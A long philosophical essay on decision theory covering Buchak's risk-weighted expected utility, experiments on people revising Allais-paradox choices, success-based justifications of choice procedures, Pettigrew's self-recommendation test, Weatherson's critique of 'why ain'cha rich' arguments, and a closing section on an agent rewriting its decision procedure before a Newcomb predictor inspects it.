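Lara Buchak keeps both of the common preferences and gives up the sure-thing principle. The preferences are consistent under her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, in which a function r weights each improvement according to the chance of getting it. Suppose that nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that r(p) = p².

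| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

With these utilities, someone who maximises expected utility chooses Gambles 2 and 4, and someone with this r chooses Gambles 1 and 4.

Buchak's defence is that a person may reasonably care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as the least it could pay. Someone who considers the tickets a few at a time will overlook these features. In the first choice, the $500,000 on tickets 12 to 100 is part of a guarantee, which she loses if she takes Gamble 2. In the second choice, she has no guarantee to lose. Allais had something similar in mind. According to Mongin, he meant the problem as an argument about how a rational person, especially a very prudent one,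 may choose, and most economists only later came to treat it as evidence about how people do choose.

Buchak used two verdicts about cases to reject the sure-thing principle, but she kept most of the structure around it. She still rules out circular preferences and holds that an act is better if it pays more on every ticket. She also keeps a restricted form of the sure-thing principle, for acts whose payoffs put the tickets in the same order from worst to best. The revision has a drawback, though. If the person in the example learned that the ticket was one of the first eleven, she would value ten chances in eleven of the larger prize at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and would prefer them to the certain $500,000. If she learned that it was any other ticket, she wouldn't care which gamble she had. Yet before she knows which ticket it is, she chooses Gamble 1. Savage would consider this the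 businessman's mistake, but Buchak thinks it is what caring about a guarantee means.

### Asking people to reconsider

Savage and Buchak are theorists with a stake in the answer, but several researchers have put the same conflict to other people and let them revise. Mongin describes the earliest of these studies, which Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) ran with business people. After they made a version of Allais's choices, MacCrimmon showed them two written answers, supposedly from other participants. One defended choices that fit the principle, and the other defended Allais's pattern by appeal to certainty. Participants wrote down which answer they favoured and why, repeated the exercise twice with small variations, and then discussed their reasons with him in person. In the interviews they moved towards the principle. Mongin points out that it is hard to tell whether this was reflection or persuasion,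 because a participant may take what the experimenter intends as a clarification to be an argument.

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) therefore replaced the interview with another round of choices. Their 29 participants chose, read an argument against their choice, and chose again. In the final round, 17 chose in Allais's way. In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky asked other people to rate the arguments for both sides before making any choices. These participants tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but then mostly chose in line with expected utility theory. Slovic and Tversky didn't know how to reconcile the two results. Neither result deserves much weight, because the choices were hypothetical and there were so few participants.

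In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people about principles before having them choose between lotteries, and paid them according to their answers. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw six standard principles as diagrams with coloured circles. For each principle, they decided whether to have it applied to choices between lotteries on their behalf or to choose for themselves. To check for people who might agree to anything, the study also included an absurd opposite of each principle (for instance, if you prefer A to B and B to C, take C over A). Participants accepted the standard principles about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time. They then chose between lotteries of the kind that had led people to break the principles in earlier studies. Participants who broke a principle they had accepted were shown the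 principle and their choices side by side. They could withdraw from the principle, change their choices, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Two of the six principles matter most here. Under *independence*, a preference between two lotteries should stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Under *branch independence*, a preference should stay the same when the part that the two lotteries share is replaced, as Savage's table illustrates. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people, using independence and its opposite. The percentages below are shares of conflicts, and one person could have several conflicts.

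| Rule (number of conflicts) | Left the conflict | Gave up the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six principles, lab (468) | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Branch independence, lab (22) | 41% | 0% | 55% | 5% |
| Independence, lab (96) | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| All six opposites, lab (124) | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online (471) | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
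| Opposite of independence, online (216) | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their violations as mistakes, much as Savage did. The laboratory results support this fairly well, since people who resolved a conflict usually sided with a standard principle against their choices, but with their choices against an absurd principle. The online results support it less well, because people changed their choices to fit the opposite of independence just as often as to fit independence itself. At least some of the revision may be a readiness to go along with any rule one has agreed to. Online participants who scored above average on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were about as likely to give up independence (30%) as to change their choices (27%). Those who scored below average were more likely to change their choices (36%) than to give up independence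 (17%).

A later experiment at the University of Osnabrück returned to Slovic and Tversky's method, with 147 participants and real money. The display showed what each gamble paid on each ticket, so participants could see the structure that Savage had to draw for himself. After choosing, the 60 people who had violated the sure-thing principle read Savage's case for it, and the 87 who had respected it read Allais's case for violating it. Then they all chose again. Of the 60 violators, 32 switched to following the principle, but 33 of the other 87 switched to violating it, so the number of violators went from 60 to 61.

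The kind of violation did change. At first, Allais's pattern was about as common as the reverse pattern (Gambles 2 and 3, in Savage's numbering), which nobody defends. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. The experimenters concluded that his argument was more persuasive, because 31 people moved from the principle to his pattern and only 16 moved the other way. That seems too quick, because more people were in a position to move to his pattern than away from it. All 87 people who had respected the principle read Allais's argument, whereas the published counts imply that at most 42 people began with his pattern and read Savage's. So 36% of those who could have moved to Allais's pattern did, compared with at least 38% of those who could have moved from it to the principle.

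### Why the results differ

Nielsen and Rehbeck's results seem to support Savage, while the Osnabrück results seem to favor neither side. Much of the difference comes from who had the chance to revise. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered it only to people whose choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, so revision could hardly do anything except reduce the number of conflicts. In Osnabrück everyone chose again, including people who had followed the principle the first time. Among those who had first violated it, 53% switched to following it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, people changed their choices in 55% of the conflicts with branch independence. The evidence from the two studies therefore conflicts less than their conclusions do, although the two figures count slightly different things and the second is based on only 22 conflicts.

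What people read before revising probably matters too. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw an explanation of how their choices broke the rule, but no argument for breaking it. In Slovic and Tversky's first experiment, as in Osnabrück, people who had kept to the principle read an argument for breaking it, and a majority of Slovic and Tversky's participants ended up siding with Allais. The working paper *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes experiments that introduce a principle in the abstract from those that confront people with their choices. Someone may well accept a principle when it is about coloured circles and reject it when she sees that it would cost her a guaranteed fortune.

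### What the experiments can show about justification

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010 that behavior is rational for a person if she doesn't want to change it after seeing it analyzed. By this test, the common preferences in Allais's problem were irrational for Savage and are rational for Buchak. Experiments like these come close to applying Gilboa's test directly, but counting how many participants stand by a principle doesn't show whether it is correct, because most of them could be wrong.

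The experiments bear on a claim that theorists have used as a premise, that people readily accept the sure-thing principle. Savage wrote that, with one possible exception, he knew of no other principle for decisions "that finds such ready acceptance". If part of the case for the principle is that nearly everyone accepts it on reflection, it matters that, after reading a single argument, 33 of 87 people dropped it and 32 of 60 adopted it. A judgement that changes with the last argument a person read isn't yet a considered judgement in Rawls's sense, so a theorist should be wary of using it as evidence for or against the principle.

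Most participants also didn't have time to reach anything like an equilibrium. In more than a third of the conflicts in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people kept both the rule and the choices that broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that fatigue was partly responsible. In a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. A person can know that her rule and her choices conflict and still have good reason to leave the conflict unresolved for a while. Harman notes that checking all of one's beliefs for consistency would take an impossible amount of work, and that someone who discovers an inconsistency isn't always wise to drop everything else until she has removed it.

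### Different starting points

Even with unlimited time, people might settle on different theories. Savage and Buchak each adjusted their principles and judgements until the principles fit the judgements, and they arrived at incompatible theories. If both were in reflective equilibrium, it is unclear why reaching it should count in favour of a theory at all.

Harman describes experiments that make this worry worse. Participants in simulated trials first gave their opinions on general questions, such as how reliable a certain kind of eyewitness identification is, or whether posting on a computer bulletin board is more like writing in a newspaper or talking on the telephone. They then judged a difficult case that depended on those questions. Some found the defendant guilty and others didn't, but people on both sides were very confident. Their opinions on the general questions had also shifted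 to support their verdicts. Each participant ended up with a coherent view, and the adjustment itself seems to have produced much of their confidence.

The usual reply is that these equilibria are too narrow, and that people would converge if they considered rival principles and the reasons for them. That would help jurors who never heard the other side, but it helps less with Allais's problem, because Savage had heard Allais's case and Buchak knows Savage's. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, argues that Savage and Allais failed to find common ground because they disagreed about what an axiom is. Savage treated axioms as generalised characterisations, while Allais treated each one as an exact claim that observations could refute directly. Mongin would object to treating Allais's challenge as empirical, but on either reading the two men had no agreed way to tell what should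 count against an axiom. Wider reflection can't be relied on to remove such a disagreement, because the disagreement affects how each man would weigh whatever he discovered.

A better reply is that any method of assessing principles has this problem. A person has to start from something she accepts, and if she sets aside all her own judgements because others have different ones, she has nothing left to assess a principle with. Her equilibrium still gives her a reason to hold her theory, roughly as following her evidence gives her a reason for her conclusion even if someone with different evidence has a reason for another. This seems right, but it makes a large concession, that if there is one correct theory of how to weigh risk, Savage or Buchak (or both) went wrong without making any mistake by their own standards. Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium.

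A person can at least check how much her answer depends on the order in which she reads different descriptions of the same choice. Savage saw Allais's choices described first by probabilities and then by lottery tickets. Someone else could start with the tickets, settle her preferences, and read Allais's original wording a week later. If both orders lead to the same preferences, the order doesn't explain them. If they don't, she should be less confident in both answers, however well each fits with the rest of what she thinks.

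## Can a decision theory be judged by its own standard?

Savage and Buchak reached incompatible theories of risk by much the same method, so anyone choosing between them might look for a test that relies less on judgements about cases. People choose in order to get what they want, so one possible test is which way of choosing gets them the most of it. But applying this test requires working out how much each way of choosing can be expected to get someone, and decision theorists disagree about how to do that.

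### Success as the standard

The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen both judged ways of choosing by their success, meaning whether they get a person what she herself wants, whatever that is. Gauthier used this standard to argue against standard game theory, and McClennen used it against standard decision theory. McClennen called this approach *pragmatic foundationalism*. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice* (2007), divides it into two claims: a procedure can't be correct if it fails to produce successful choices, and a procedure is rational if it does produce them.

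Many writers besides these two make the first claim. Suppose someone prefers a pear to an apple, a fig to a pear and an apple to a fig, and will pay ten cents for each swap to something she prefers. If she starts with an apple, a trader can sell her the pear, then the fig, then the apple again. She ends up with the fruit she started with and thirty cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump, and they use it to argue that circular preferences are irrational because they are bad for the person who has them.

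Neither claim can be about how a single gamble turns out. If someone who cares only about money turns down $1 for a 10% chance of $100 and wins nothing, she was unlucky but didn't choose badly. Verbeek therefore leaves chance aside at first and considers a person who chooses in stages and knows where each path leads.

His example has three outcomes, A, B and C. The person first chooses whether to take B or continue, and if she continues, she must choose between A and C. Suppose a woman is invited to a party. She would most like to go and leave at ten (A). Her second choice is to stay at home (B), and her last is to go and stay until three (C). But she knows that once she is there, she will prefer staying until three to leaving at ten.

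McClennen proposed three requirements on planning. *Dynamic consistency* requires that a plan acceptable at the start remain acceptable while one carries it out. *Normal and extensive form coincidence* requires a person to plan for the same outcome whether she can reach it by one choice or needs several. *Separability* requires her to treat the options left at each stage as if she were meeting them for the first time. The woman can't meet all three, and three ways of planning each give up a different one.

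| Way of planning | What she does | Outcome | Requirement she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Plans to leave at ten, then changes her mind | C | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Foresees the change and stays at home | B | Normal and extensive form coincidence |
| Resolute | Plans to leave at ten and does so | A | Separability |

If success is the standard, resolute planning wins. (McClennen himself claimed less, and counted an outcome as best only if the earlier and the later self could agree that it was.)

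Gauthier's main example was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two people make an agreement. Each gets $300 if both keep it and $100 if both break it. If only one breaks it, she gets $400 and the other gets nothing. Each does $100 better by breaking it, whatever the other does, so someone who always maximises her own utility will break it. But people who can tell what she is like won't cooperate with her, and she will end up with $100. Gauthier recommended *constrained maximisation*, which means keeping mutually beneficial agreements with people who will keep theirs, and otherwise maximising. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other get $300 each. Darwall (1986) points out in *Rational Agent, Rational Act* that this depends on people being able to read one another's motives fairly well. With these payoffs, a maximiser who could pass as trustworthy more than two times in three would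 average over $300.

### Velleman's circle and Parfit's dilemma

David Velleman rejected this style of argument in "Deciding How to Decide" (1997). In Verbeek's account, Velleman accepts that success can be a reason to choose an act or a plan, but not a reason to choose a procedure for choosing. If adopting a procedure were a practical choice like any other, the correct procedure of choice would govern it too, and the argument would assume what it was meant to establish. Suppose the party-goer decides to become resolute because that will get her A. A sophisticated planner will object that A was never available, since the party-goer isn't going to leave at ten. Whether resoluteness succeeds depends on which plans she can count as available, and resolute and sophisticated planners disagree about which plans those are.

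She also can't escape the circle by using one procedure to justify another, according to an argument in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). As Darwall explains the argument, Gauthier seems to use ordinary maximisation to recommend constrained maximisation. The two theories conflict, so if ordinary maximisation is correct, constrained maximisation is incorrect, however useful it would be to adopt. If ordinary maximisation is incorrect, its recommendation gives constrained maximisation no support.

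Parfit also denied that a theory is false if people who follow it would do better by following another. Acquiring a disposition and later acting on it are separate acts, so someone can consistently regard the first as rational and the second as irrational. He borrowed an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber is about to threaten a man who has a drug that will briefly make him behave randomly. Threats are useless against someone who can't respond to them, so it is rational for the man to take the drug, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational.

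Darwall finds a reply to Parfit in Gauthier's book. Gauthier held that we should assess dispositions first, and that an act is rational if it follows a principle by which a fully rational person would be disposed to choose. He then doesn't need the premise that an act is rational only if it maximises utility. Schelling's case isn't a counterexample either, because the drugged man isn't following any principle. But Darwall also sees a tension in this view. Gauthier counts a disposition as rational because it maximises the person's utility. If maximising utility makes a disposition rational, it is hard to see why it shouldn't make an act rational directly, and keeping the agreement doesn't maximise her utility when the time comes to act.

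MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* describes the reversion problem. Suppose that others cooperate first because they can see that a woman is disposed to reciprocate. Once they have cooperated, the most useful disposition for her is one to defect. If success determines which disposition is rational, she should switch, and people who can foresee the switch won't cooperate in the first place.

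In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) said his aim was for his life to go as well as possible, but he questioned the natural assumption that he should therefore assess each act directly by its effect on how well his life goes. According to MacIntosh, Gauthier now thought that a person should carry out an intention only if she still expects to do better than if she had never formed it. Under this test, she shouldn't carry out a threat that has failed to deter, but she should keep an agreement that the other side has already kept. MacIntosh argues that the reversion problem remains, because once the others have cooperated, a new intention to defect also passes the revised test.

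Velleman's second objection is that almost any principle can support itself if success can be defined to suit it. One example is the principle that one should always cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even with people who are certain to defect. Someone who follows it will often end up with nothing. But if success means making an effort to cooperate, following the principle and accepting it both bring success every time. The definition is absurd, but Verbeek notes that a pragmatist who requires only self-support isn't entitled to say so. Gauthier and McClennen would insist that success means satisfying the person's own preferences. That seems right, but it is a claim about the purpose of choosing, and they would need to support it with something other than the success of people who accept it.

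### Pure and imperfect procedures

Verbeek doesn't think the charge of circularity alone defeats the pragmatist. Asked why success should matter, the pragmatist will answer that caring about success brings success, and she won't see this as a fault. She thinks accepting a procedure means adopting it, not believing something about it, so in her view it needs no evidence that it is true. Her argument begs the question only for those who already think that accepting a procedure means believing it to be correct.

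The two sides disagree about the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A millionaire offers a woman $1 million if tonight she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a day or two, and she can keep the money whether or not she drinks it. Tomorrow she will have no reason to drink, so if she is a sophisticated planner, she can't form the intention. If she is myopic, the millionaire won't believe her. If she is resolute, she collects the million. A pragmatist counts this in favour of resoluteness. Her critic thinks the money is irrelevant, because a reward for believing something isn't evidence that it is true.

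To settle the matter, Verbeek asks whether a way of choosing is a pure or an imperfect procedure. Following a *pure* procedure, in his sense, is necessary for success and guarantees it. An *imperfect* procedure is meant to produce a result but can fail to. Forming beliefs on the evidence is imperfect, because careful people sometimes reach false conclusions and careless ones sometimes guess right, so the truth of a belief doesn't show that the person was rational to hold it. Velleman thinks choosing is also imperfect, whereas the pragmatist needs it to be pure.

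Gauthier denied the analogy. A person may see that her life would go better if she believed something that the evidence doesn't support. In Verbeek's example, someone in Stalin's Russia would have been safer believing everything the Communist Party claimed. Gauthier thought that nobody can see that an act would make her life go better when the act is irrational. Buying a lottery ticket may be irrational and still turn out well, but it would be rational for someone who knew that the ticket would win. Verbeek replies that Gauthier compared the wrong things, because truth is to belief what success is to action. The proper comparison is with someone who sees that she would have more true beliefs if she ignored good methods of inquiry. Nobody can be in that position either, since whatever showed her this would be evidence, and good methods take evidence into account.

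If the analogy holds, actual success is neither necessary nor sufficient for a procedure to be rational. Verbeek thinks a justified belief that the procedure will succeed is necessary. This is persuasive, but it does not resolve the disagreement about Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers and two-boxers each believe that their own theory can be expected to succeed and disagree about which expectation is relevant.

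Verbeek also doubts that resolute planning is more successful in every case with the structure of the party example. In one of his cases, a woman wants to minimise regret, the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got from the options available. A, B and C are now lotteries whose prizes depend on which of three events occurs, and she has no idea how likely each event is.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret, all three available | Largest regret, only A and C |
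|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so her preferences alone don't make any of the three the best outcome. She prefers A when all three are available, but C once B is gone. Verbeek argues that she should still be resolute, because someone who cares about regret should keep taking into account the option she passed up.

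Verbeek's other two cases have the same pattern of preferences, but he thinks they have different answers. A man who is tempted to try an addictive drug once and then stop should be sophisticated and never start, since he can't rely on his later willpower. A boy who finds girls revolting, and expects to change his mind in a year or so, could prevent the change by enrolling in an all-male boarding school, but he should be myopic and let it happen. The verdict on the boy is the least secure, because it depends on the judgement that his later preferences are better than his present ones, which Verbeek admits goes beyond instrumental rationality. One could equally say that the boy is wrong about what is worth wanting, and that his case has no lesson about how to plan.

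Verbeek finds no single procedure that is right in all three cases, so he speculates that justification here is *coherentist*. Success is then one consideration among many, and none is the foundation for the rest. This would suit Neurath's sailors, who have no foundation either, but it brings back the problem that different people can reach coherent views that conflict.

### Immodest methods

A weaker test, which doesn't assume that success justifies a theory, is whether a person who used the theory to choose between theories would be permitted to choose it. David Lewis applied a similar test to methods of forming beliefs in "Immodest Inductive Methods" (1971). An inductive method takes a person from evidence to credences, and she can use those credences to estimate how accurate each available method will be, including her own. Lewis called a method *immodest* if, by its own estimates, no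 rival is more accurate. He thought that nobody could fully trust a method that wasn't immodest, since it would be like a consumer magazine whose reviewers rated a rival magazine a best buy and their own unacceptable.

Whether a method is immodest can depend on the measure of accuracy. Suppose a method yields a 70% credence in rain, and the penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the distance between the credence and the truth, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Calculated with the method's own credence, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for a credence of 70% and 0.3 for certainty of rain. If the penalty is the distance itself, the expected penalties are 0.42 and 0.3, so someone who trusts the method should prefer one that makes her certain of rain. A method may therefore fail the test because of the measure rather than a flaw in the method.

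Adam Elga made a related argument in "How to Disagree about How to Disagree" (2010). He considered the policy of always moving one's opinion towards those of equally well-informed people who disagree. Such people also disagree about this policy, so someone who applies it to itself may have to abandon it for a rival. She then has incompatible instructions, like the reader of a magazine that recommends one toaster and also recommends following a second magazine, which recommends a different toaster. Elga concluded that a fundamental policy must be dogmatic about its own correctness to be consistent. He didn't think it arbitrary to exempt the policy from itself, because every fundamental policy needs the same exemption. If he is right, the exemption is no evidence for any particular policy, since foolish policies can have it too.

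### How to use a theory to choose between theories

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, applies the test to decision theories. He starts from a weakness in arguments like the money pump. Suppose a person can have either 1 unit of utility for certain or 3 units if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. She then chooses between 1 unit for certain and 3 units if it doesn't rain and nothing otherwise. Under maximin she takes the certain unit both times and ends up with 2, though the other two options together would have given her 3 whatever the weather. But maximin may do well in other decisions. To assess it fairly, we would have to weigh its results across all the decisions a person might face, and weighing possible results is what decision theories are for. Pettigrew concludes that we must use the theory itself to do the weighing, to avoid begging the question.

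Pettigrew calls a decision theory *self-recommending* if it is among the permissible options when a person uses it to choose between decision theories, and *self-undermining* if it isn't. The test is an ordinary decision problem with theories in place of acts. The person doesn't know which decision she will face, which state of the world is actual, or which option she would pick in a tie. Once these are fixed, each theory leads her to a particular act, which has a definite utility. In his main version, every decision she might face has two options and two states, with utilities between 0 and 1, and which decision she faces is independent of which state is actual.

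Expected utility theory passes. Suppose for simplicity that she might face any of a finite list of decisions D, with credence μ(D) in each. The expected utility of using a theory T is then

EU(T) = Σ μ(D) · EU(the act she chooses in D if she uses T)

Someone who maximises expected utility makes the last term as high as possible in every decision, so no other theory can give her a higher total.

Buchak's risk-weighted theory fails for many attitudes to risk. A simplified version of one of Pettigrew's cases shows why. A ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. Its price will be $20 with probability 1/4 and $60 otherwise. For the person deciding whether to buy it, utility equals money, and she squares her probabilities, so r(p) = p². If the price turns out to be $20, buying is worth −20 + (0.5)² × 100 = $5 to her, so she buys. If it is $60, buying is worth −$35, so she refuses.

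Before she knows the price, using her own theory amounts to a single gamble. She has a one in eight chance of losing $20, a three in four chance of breaking even and a one in eight chance of gaining $80. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

−20 + (7/8)² × 20 + (1/8)² × 80 = −20 + 15.31 + 1.25 = −3.44

If she used maximin instead, she would refuse the ticket at either price and get exactly 0, so by her own theory she should prefer to decide by maximin. Her chance of winning was one in two when she knew the price was $20, but it is only one in eight beforehand, and squaring shrinks a small probability proportionally much more than a large one.

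In this example she would prefer to be more cautious than she is. In Pettigrew's main version, someone who squares her probabilities (with a credence of 0.3 in the first state and a uniform distribution over the decisions) would prefer to be less cautious, raising them instead to some power between about 1.2 and 2. She would not go all the way to expected utility theory, which corresponds to a power of 1. Pettigrew found failures for every power he tried from 0.5 to 2 except 1, but he has not proved that every attitude to risk other than neutrality fails.

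Most rules for people with imprecise credences fail too. Someone with an imprecise credence might say only that the chance of rain is between 10% and 30%. Under one popular rule, *maximality*, she may choose an option unless some alternative has a higher expected utility on every credence in her range. In the cases Pettigrew calculates, following maximality has a lower expected utility, on every credence in her range, than acting as though her credence were the midpoint. Part of the reason is presumably that maximality leaves many choices open, so she has to pick without regard to the utilities. The midpoint rule passes the test, but it defeats the purpose of having imprecise credences, since someone who follows it chooses just as she would with a precise credence of 20%.

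Maximin passes, but this is unimpressive because it ranks all theories equally. The person might face a decision in which both options yield 0 in the actual state, so the worst possible result of using any theory is 0. By this standard she may use maximin, expected utility theory, or a theory that always picks the option with the worse worst case. Pettigrew shows that a stricter version of maximin passes too. This version also excludes an option if an alternative is at least as good in every state and better in some.

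### What passing and failing show

Pettigrew argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct. Anything a correct theory classifies as impermissible is impermissible, so if a theory that classifies its own use as impermissible were correct, using it would be impermissible. But surely it can't be impermissible to use a theory that always gives the right answers. He excludes the obvious exceptions, problems like Gauthier's and Schelling's, by assuming that the people in his cases can always work out what their theory requires and that nobody rewards or punishes them for using it.

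A defender of Buchak's theory can still question the step from single choices to the whole pattern. On her theory, a person may buy the ticket at $20 and may refuse it at $60, but she may not settle on that pattern in advance, when she faces it as one gamble. These verdicts conflict only if she should plan for the same outcome whether she chooses once or in stages. That is one of McClennen's three requirements, and sophisticated planners already reject it. The failure also has the same source as a feature that Buchak accepts in Allais's problem, where a person's preference between gambles can change no matter which group of tickets she learns contains the winner.

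But here the feature can cost her money. Before the price is known, the woman with the ticket would pay up to $3.44 to have someone stop her buying it. If the price turns out to be $20, she would pay up to $5 to regain the freedom to buy it. She can't endorse her own theory as a policy for decisions she hasn't seen yet, and she knows this. That counts against the theory but doesn't refute it.

Passing its own test is weaker evidence for a theory than failing is against it. A theory that permits every available act passes, as Pettigrew acknowledges. Expected utility theory and the stricter maximin also pass, though they conflict with each other. Expected utility theory passes because a person who uses it values an uncertain mixture of decisions at the average of what each is worth to her. Buchak's theory rejects that way of valuing mixtures, so someone who is unsure whether to value them that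 way learns little from a test whose result depends on doing so.

The test doesn't settle the dispute between CDT and EDT either. Pettigrew's proof is for Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which the states are independent of what the person chooses, and he leaves the causal and evidential versions for later work. Newcomb's problem shows why a neutral result is unlikely. Suppose a person already standing in front of the boxes can choose which theory to decide by. If she assesses the theories causally, using EDT will leave her $1,000 worse off than using CDT, whatever is in the closed box. If she assesses them evidentially, using EDT is worth $990,000 and using CDT $11,000, so each theory comes out best by its own standard. But if she had to choose before the predictor examined her, even a causal assessment would favour becoming a one-boxer, which matters a lot for agents that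 can alter themselves. The result can therefore depend on when she applies the test as well as on which theory she applies.

### Why ain'cha rich?

Evidential decision theorists have a more direct argument from success. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a version by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. They argue that one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, and that everyone can see this. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better, and causal decision theorists are committed to the foreseeably worse option. They conclude that it is rational to take one box.

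Lewis, a two-boxer, named the argument in "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981). He agreed that one-boxers end up richer, but replied that the riches were reserved for the irrational, since two-boxers usually have no million to take. He didn't expect this to persuade one-boxers and regarded the dispute as a standoff.

Both sides can measure success in money, so the argument is less neutral than it looks. In a single choice, evidential decision theorists whose credences match the actual frequencies maximise the average return among people who perform the same act, so nobody can beat them on that measure. Causal decision theorists compare people whose closed boxes have the same contents, and on that measure two-boxers are always $1,000 ahead. Each side wins by its own measure, so we need a reason to prefer one measure before we can say who has succeeded.

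Weatherson argues that evidential decision theorists can't rely on the argument even by their own way of counting, because they can do worse on average when they learn something partway through. He describes a game between a person, whom he calls Chooser, and a demon who predicts her strategy almost perfectly. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows the result to Chooser but not to the demon. Chooser announces "Up" or "Down", and the demon, who wants to be right, guesses how the coin landed. Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

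| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Chooser says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Chooser says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Chooser says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Chooser says Down | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, Chooser should say Up on any sensible theory, and the demon knows this. What matters is what she does after tails. If the demon predicted that she would say Up then too, her announcement gives it no information, so it tosses a coin of its own to decide what to guess. It also tosses a coin if her announcement surprises it. If it predicted Down after tails, it takes Up as a sign of heads and Down as a sign of tails. Her expected payoffs after tails are therefore:

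| | Demon predicted Up after tails | Demon predicted Down after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

The demon is almost always right, so an evidential decision theorist compares 34 with 44 and says Down. Over many games she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Causal decision theorists disagree about problems like this, where neither act is better on both predictions. On Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT, Chooser in effect compares the sums of the two rows, 74 and 66, and says Up. She then says Up however the coin lands, so the demon can only guess, and her average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127. The evidential decision theorist does worse because saying Down after tails lets the demon infer heads whenever she says Up, so she never gets the 400.

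She could reply that the 400 wasn't available to her once the coin had landed tails, and that Down was then her best option. This is true, but two-boxers say the same about the missing million, so if she accepts the reply here, she should accept it from them.

The game isn't an argument for Gallow's theory, since people who follow it do worse on average in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson points out that if the 400 were replaced by a number below 60, the evidential decision theorist would do better on average in this game too. Changing that number doesn't affect the payoffs after tails, which is the only point where the two theories differ. The comparison of averages therefore depends on a number that is irrelevant to the decision under both theories.

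Ian Wells had already described a two-stage game in which evidential decision theorists do worse than causal ones. They pay at the first stage to restrict their options at the second, because they expect to make a choice there that looks bad to them now. Ahmed objected that the comparison was unfair, because people who expect to use EDT later have different evidence at the first stage from people who expect to use CDT. Weatherson replies that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects to find a million in the closed box and the two-boxer expects it to be empty. Weatherson's own game avoids the objection, because everyone who sees tails has the same evidence about what she would have done after heads.

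By contrast, someone who follows FDT would assess her plan for the whole game, so she would say Up after both results and would also take one box in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson limits his conclusion to theories on which only what can still happen matters, and leaves open whether defenders of FDT, such as Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, may use the argument. They can use it consistently, but it gives them little independent support. They think the average over the whole game is the right measure because they already accept FDT.

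The forum essay *Winning isn't enough* (2024) makes a more general case against treating success as the test of rationality. Nobody can choose by actual results, because they come after the choice, so the advice to do what wins has to mean something like doing what can be expected to win. To work that out, a person needs principles about what to believe and how to weigh the possibilities. If she tries to support those principles by the results she expects from them, she has to use the same principles to form that expectation.

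## What would an agent become if it could rewrite its own decision procedure?

People can seldom change how they choose just by deciding to, but a computer program that can edit its own code might do so easily. The procedure it would adopt depends on when it can make the edit. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist has a strong reason to become a one-boxer before the predictor examines her, but no reason to become one once she is standing in front of the boxes.

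### A rewrite on Monday

Suppose an agent follows causal decision theory (CDT) and cares only about money. On Monday it may rewrite its decision procedure however it likes. On Tuesday a predictor that is right 99% of the time examines the agent's code and puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. A second box holds $1,000. On Wednesday the agent chooses whether to take only the closed box or both boxes.

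If the agent leaves its code alone, it will take both boxes on Wednesday, because by then nothing it does can affect the closed box. The predictor will probably foresee this, so on Monday the agent can expect $11,000 if it stays as it is and $990,000 if it turns itself into a one-boxer. An evidential decision theorist compares these same figures in front of the boxes. A causal decision theorist can use them on Monday, because changing the code then affects what the predictor finds. Under CDT, the agent should therefore rewrite itself and be willing to pay up to $979,000 to do so.

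The agent would gain nothing by becoming a one-boxer with a hidden instruction to change back on Wednesday morning, because the predictor forecasts the choice itself and anyone who reads the code will find the instruction.

Suppose the predictor examines the agent on Sunday instead. By Monday the closed box is already either full or empty, so becoming a one-boxer would only cost the agent $1,000, and it leaves its code alone. The predictor probably foresaw that too and left the box empty, so the agent usually ends up with $1,000.

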